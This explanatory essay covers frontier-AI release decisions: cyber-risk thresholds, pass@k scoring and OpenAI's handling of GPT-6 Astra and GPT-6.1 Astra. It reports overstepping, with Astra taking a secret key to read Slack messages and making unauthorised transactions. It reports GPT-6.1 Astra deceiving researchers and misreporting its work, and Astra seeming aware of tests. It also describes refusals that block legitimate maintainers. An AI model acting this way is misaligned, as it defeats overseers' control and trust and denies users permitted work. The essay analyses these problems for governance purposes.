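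Release decisions may benefit from some room for judgment. Thresholds based on the likelihood and severity of harm measure risk most directly, according to the Forum, but are hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders reviews the test results and can account for problems that a fixed score would miss, such as a model having memorised the answers. But outsiders can't check the group's judgment, and two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same results.

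A more precise threshold might be that a person without expert training, with $10,000 and 100 attempts, has a 10% chance of taking over a typical company network. If the attempts are independent, the success rate at which a model crosses that threshold follows from

1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.1

which gives a p of about one in 950. To show with 95% confidence that a model is below that rate, a tester would need about 2,800 runs without a success. At the $85 per run that AISI paid for its long tests with Claude Opus 4.6, the runs would cost about $240,000. The tester would still have to decide what counts as a typical network, but readers could at least see what the developer had and hadn't ruled out.

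### How the counting rule changes the verdict

OpenAI's evaluators set some scores in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold. Whether a model reaches such a score can depend on how many attempts it gets at each task. A pass@k score counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Epoch AI has collected the rules for about 15 cyber benchmarks. OpenAI reported pass@12 on its capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, and pass@16 on its cyber ranges. Most of the other benchmarks use pass@1.

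Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent run. The chance that the task counts as solved then depends on the scoring rule.

| Rule | Example of its use | Chance that the task counts as solved |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications | 10% |
| pass@8 | Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, a test of stealing from cryptocurrency programs | 57% |
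| pass@12 | OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks | 72% |
| pass@16 | OpenAI's cyber ranges | 81% |

If every task in a benchmark were this hard for the model, the last column would also give its expected score. A developer that treated a score of 50% as a warning sign would ignore this model under pass@1 and investigate it under the other three rules.

The same runs can also produce very different reported results. Suppose OpenAI runs one task 16 times and one run succeeds. The success rate is 6%. The unbiased estimate of pass@12 is 75%, which is the chance that 12 runs picked at random from the 16 include the successful one. Under pass@16, the task counts as solved.

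Scores with a high k are therefore hard to convert into the chance that a single run succeeds. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If these were pass@12 scores, the average success rate per run could have been from 2.6% to 27% for GPT-5 and from 11% to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The low figures apply if all tasks were equally hard, and the high ones if each model always solved some tasks and never solved the rest.

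OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has retired its capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench because its models now score too close to the maximum. Several of the replacement tests give credit for repeated attempts. In OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, a model earns full marks on a flaw if any of five attempts achieves the final goal. If none does, the score combines the partial progress of all five, so it can be higher than the score of any single attempt.

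The security company Irregular reported both kinds of figure for ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once and averaged 27%. Astra therefore did 1.5 times as well by the first measure and more than twice as well by the second.

An estimate of an attacker's chance of success should set k to the number of attempts the attacker can make. OpenAI uses the opposite rule for its defences. In one test, an automated attacker repeatedly tries to talk the model into giving harmful help, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt, as in pass^k. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist 100 in a row only 37% of the time.

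### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began tightening its controls before it had decided on Astra's capability level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical capability and was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at Critical, and the company began the release two days later.

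The strongest evidence came from two long tests in which OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra but not give it ideas. In the first, Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second test, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

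These successes show that Astra can break into some well-protected software, but the definition of Critical requires "many" hardened systems. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the flaws were already public. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it had learned in training. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recent flaws, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

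One could reasonably argue from this evidence that Astra was just below Critical. The threshold doesn't specify a success rate or number of targets, so the evidence can't settle the question. OpenAI chose the more cautious classification.

OpenAI's decision to release a Critical model depended on a change in its rules. Under the first version of its framework, the company could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version allows a release if the company's leaders judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. As recently as December 2025, Axios described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly.

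The main safeguard is to restrict what most customers can do. By default, Astra completes 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a flaw is real), compared with 92% for approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got access first, and that other paying customers would follow but users of the free service would not get access.

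These restrictions also have to work reliably. If every exploit request had an independent 2.4% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 91% chance of at least one success in 100 requests. That probably exaggerates the danger, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again. OpenAI can also ban the attacker's account. If requests were independent and each failed one had a 20% chance of triggering a ban, the attacker would have an 11% chance of succeeding before being banned. An attacker with many accounts would have a higher chance.

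OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misuse its abilities unprompted. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have continued them. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged Astra run, the model was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications but extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

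At a million such tasks a day, these rates would mean about 630 serious flags a day for Astra and 1,350 for Sol. Astra does better by this measure, but its rate is still far too high for serious misbehaviour to be surprising. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but it still did better than Sol when OpenAI excluded those runs. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that a test without observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

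### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next version was due in October, and the company had expected a major improvement, especially in work without human assistance. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that this version had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

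Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, which draws on an AFP report, includes the explanation that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave for cancelling the model's release. She said the model was better than its predecessors in some respects but fell short in staying within its permitted scope and in telling users what work it had done.

GPT-6 Astra's main danger was that some customers would ask it for harmful things such as exploits. OpenAI could reduce that danger by limiting those requests and still sell the model for other uses, because most people who want a website or a spreadsheet don't need exploits. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, however, could affect any customer, including one with a harmless request. Inaccurate reports are especially damaging because customers rely on them to decide what to check. If an agent deletes a folder and doesn't report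 it, for example, nobody may look for the folder until the backup that could have restored it has expired.

The two decisions still overlap. OpenAI cited Astra's good behaviour as a reason for releasing it, and a model's tendency to exceed its scope matters more if it is also skilled at breaking into computers. According to Thanh Niên, AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra departed from safety rules in the institute's tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's own tests had indicated the opposite. Both results can be right if the test situations differed, but a customer can't assume that the released model is reliable just because OpenAI withheld its successor.

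OpenAI continued to develop the Astra line, and by December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The model succeeded in every run, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI had corrected the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent told to break in can do so without exceeding its scope.

### Capability and reliability in EU law

The European Union's AI Act also treats capability and reliability separately. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be appropriately accurate and robust and perform consistently throughout their lives, and providers must state their accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum level, presumably because the appropriate level differs between a credit check and a power station's safety system. The refund agent probably wouldn't count as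 high-risk.

Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A provider couldn't rebut this presumption just by showing that its model often fails.

The Act's voluntary Code of Practice addresses both questions for models with systemic risk. It lists capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and propensities as separate sources of risk. The propensities include acting against people's intentions and performing unreliably. In these terms, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra mainly because of a capability and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because of a propensity.

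OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses the category of systemic risk and describes the cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Like the company's other thresholds, this one does not quantify "significantly".

### A decision table

When deciding whether to release a system, a developer can ask whether it has a dangerous capability and whether it does its intended job reliably. Together, the answers suggest which safeguards the system needs.

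| | Reliable in the intended job | Unreliable in the intended job |
|---|---|---|
| High dangerous capability | Release it for the job. Limit dangerous functions to verified users, monitor for misuse, ban abusive accounts and protect the model's files from theft | Withhold it, or use it only in isolated tests with few permissions and someone who can stop it |
| Low dangerous capability | Release it. Recheck samples of its work and repeat the tests after each update | Use it as an assistant whose work people check before it takes effect. Limit its permissions and keep backups, or choose another system |

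OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as belonging in the top left and GPT-6.1 Astra as too unreliable to release. The bottom right includes New York City's chatbot. According to researchers at Princeton University, it gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question. The chatbot isn't a hacking threat, but a business owner who followed its advice could break the law.

The rows and columns need different tests. The row depends on the best result an attacker could get with retries, good tools and a large budget, and the column depends on how often the system does its ordinary work properly. A high failure rate in ordinary work doesn't move a system to the lower row, because a model that gets one invoice in ten wrong may still write a working exploit in one run in a hundred.

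The same model can also be acceptable for one job and not for another. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, which were designed to provoke mistakes, Astra caused an unintended outcome 3.0% of the time even when instructed to ask for approval before consequential actions. It made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests. A company might accept those rates from an agent that drafts purchase orders for a manager to sign. Letting the same agent pay suppliers unattended would be unwise on that evidence, though the rates on ordinary tasks should be lower.

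For open-weight models, most of the safeguards in the top left don't work, because the developer can't monitor users, close their accounts or withdraw the model. A developer that isn't sure which row such a model belongs in has to decide before publishing it.

### Acting before a model is reliable

Waiting to restrict a model until it attacks dependably would be a mistake if attackers can retry, because they could use the model long before then. A developer who waits would also be assuming that there is time to prepare between a model's first successes and its dependable ones. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and the next models that AISI reported on succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI took almost four weeks to get from its first warning about Astra to a release, even though it already had safeguards from earlier models to build on.

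Later users also tend to get more out of a model than testers do, so OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model succeeds in two of a hundred runs before release, the developer should expect someone to get a higher success rate later.

A rough calculation shows how sure a developer needs to be. Let q be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, H the expected harm per week if it does and the developer releases it without restrictions, and B the benefit lost per week of restriction. If the restriction would prevent the harm, it is worth imposing when

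q × H > B

Suppose H is $50 million and withholding the whole model would cost its users $3 million a week. Withholding it is worthwhile only if q is above 6%. Blocking only the model's advanced cyber functions would cost users $150,000 a week, so that restriction is worthwhile whenever q is above 0.3%. A developer that merely can't rule out a capability may therefore have good reason to block the functions that depend on it, but not to withhold the entire model.

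The numbers are invented, and H is by far the hardest to estimate. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the loss would be $100 billion, an extra one-in-10,000 chance of it per week adds an expected loss of $10 million a week.

### The cost of restricting too early

Restrictions also stop people who want to fix software. A maintainer who receives a report of a flaw often needs a proof-of-concept exploit to check whether the flaw is real, and Astra refuses to write one for most customers. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to security. If defenders wait months for access while attackers find another model, the restrictions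 could leave software less safe.

When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate customers. Suppose 1,000 of a million customers are attackers, and a filter blocks 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It blocks 900 attackers and 9,990 legitimate customers, or about 11 legitimate customers for every attacker. Checking identities, as Daybreak Blue does, can reduce the number of legitimate customers blocked, but it favours established companies over volunteers who maintain small programs.

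Some early warnings may also overstate the danger. In December 2025, OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that attacks relying on long series of attempts would be "caught pretty easily" in any defended environment. This is a better reason to delay restrictions on clumsy agents that operate on live systems than on models that write exploits, because attackers can test exploits in private.

A restriction achieves less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and conclude that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The last condition is hard to meet because a second unprotected model can still make attacks cheaper or easier.

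Delaying a release can also keep customers on a less reliable model. On OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, the rate of serious flags was about 720 per million tasks higher for GPT-5.6 Sol than for Astra. OpenAI could avoid most of those extra flags by releasing Astra for ordinary work with its cyber functions restricted. It had no equivalent option for GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model's faults were in the ordinary work itself.
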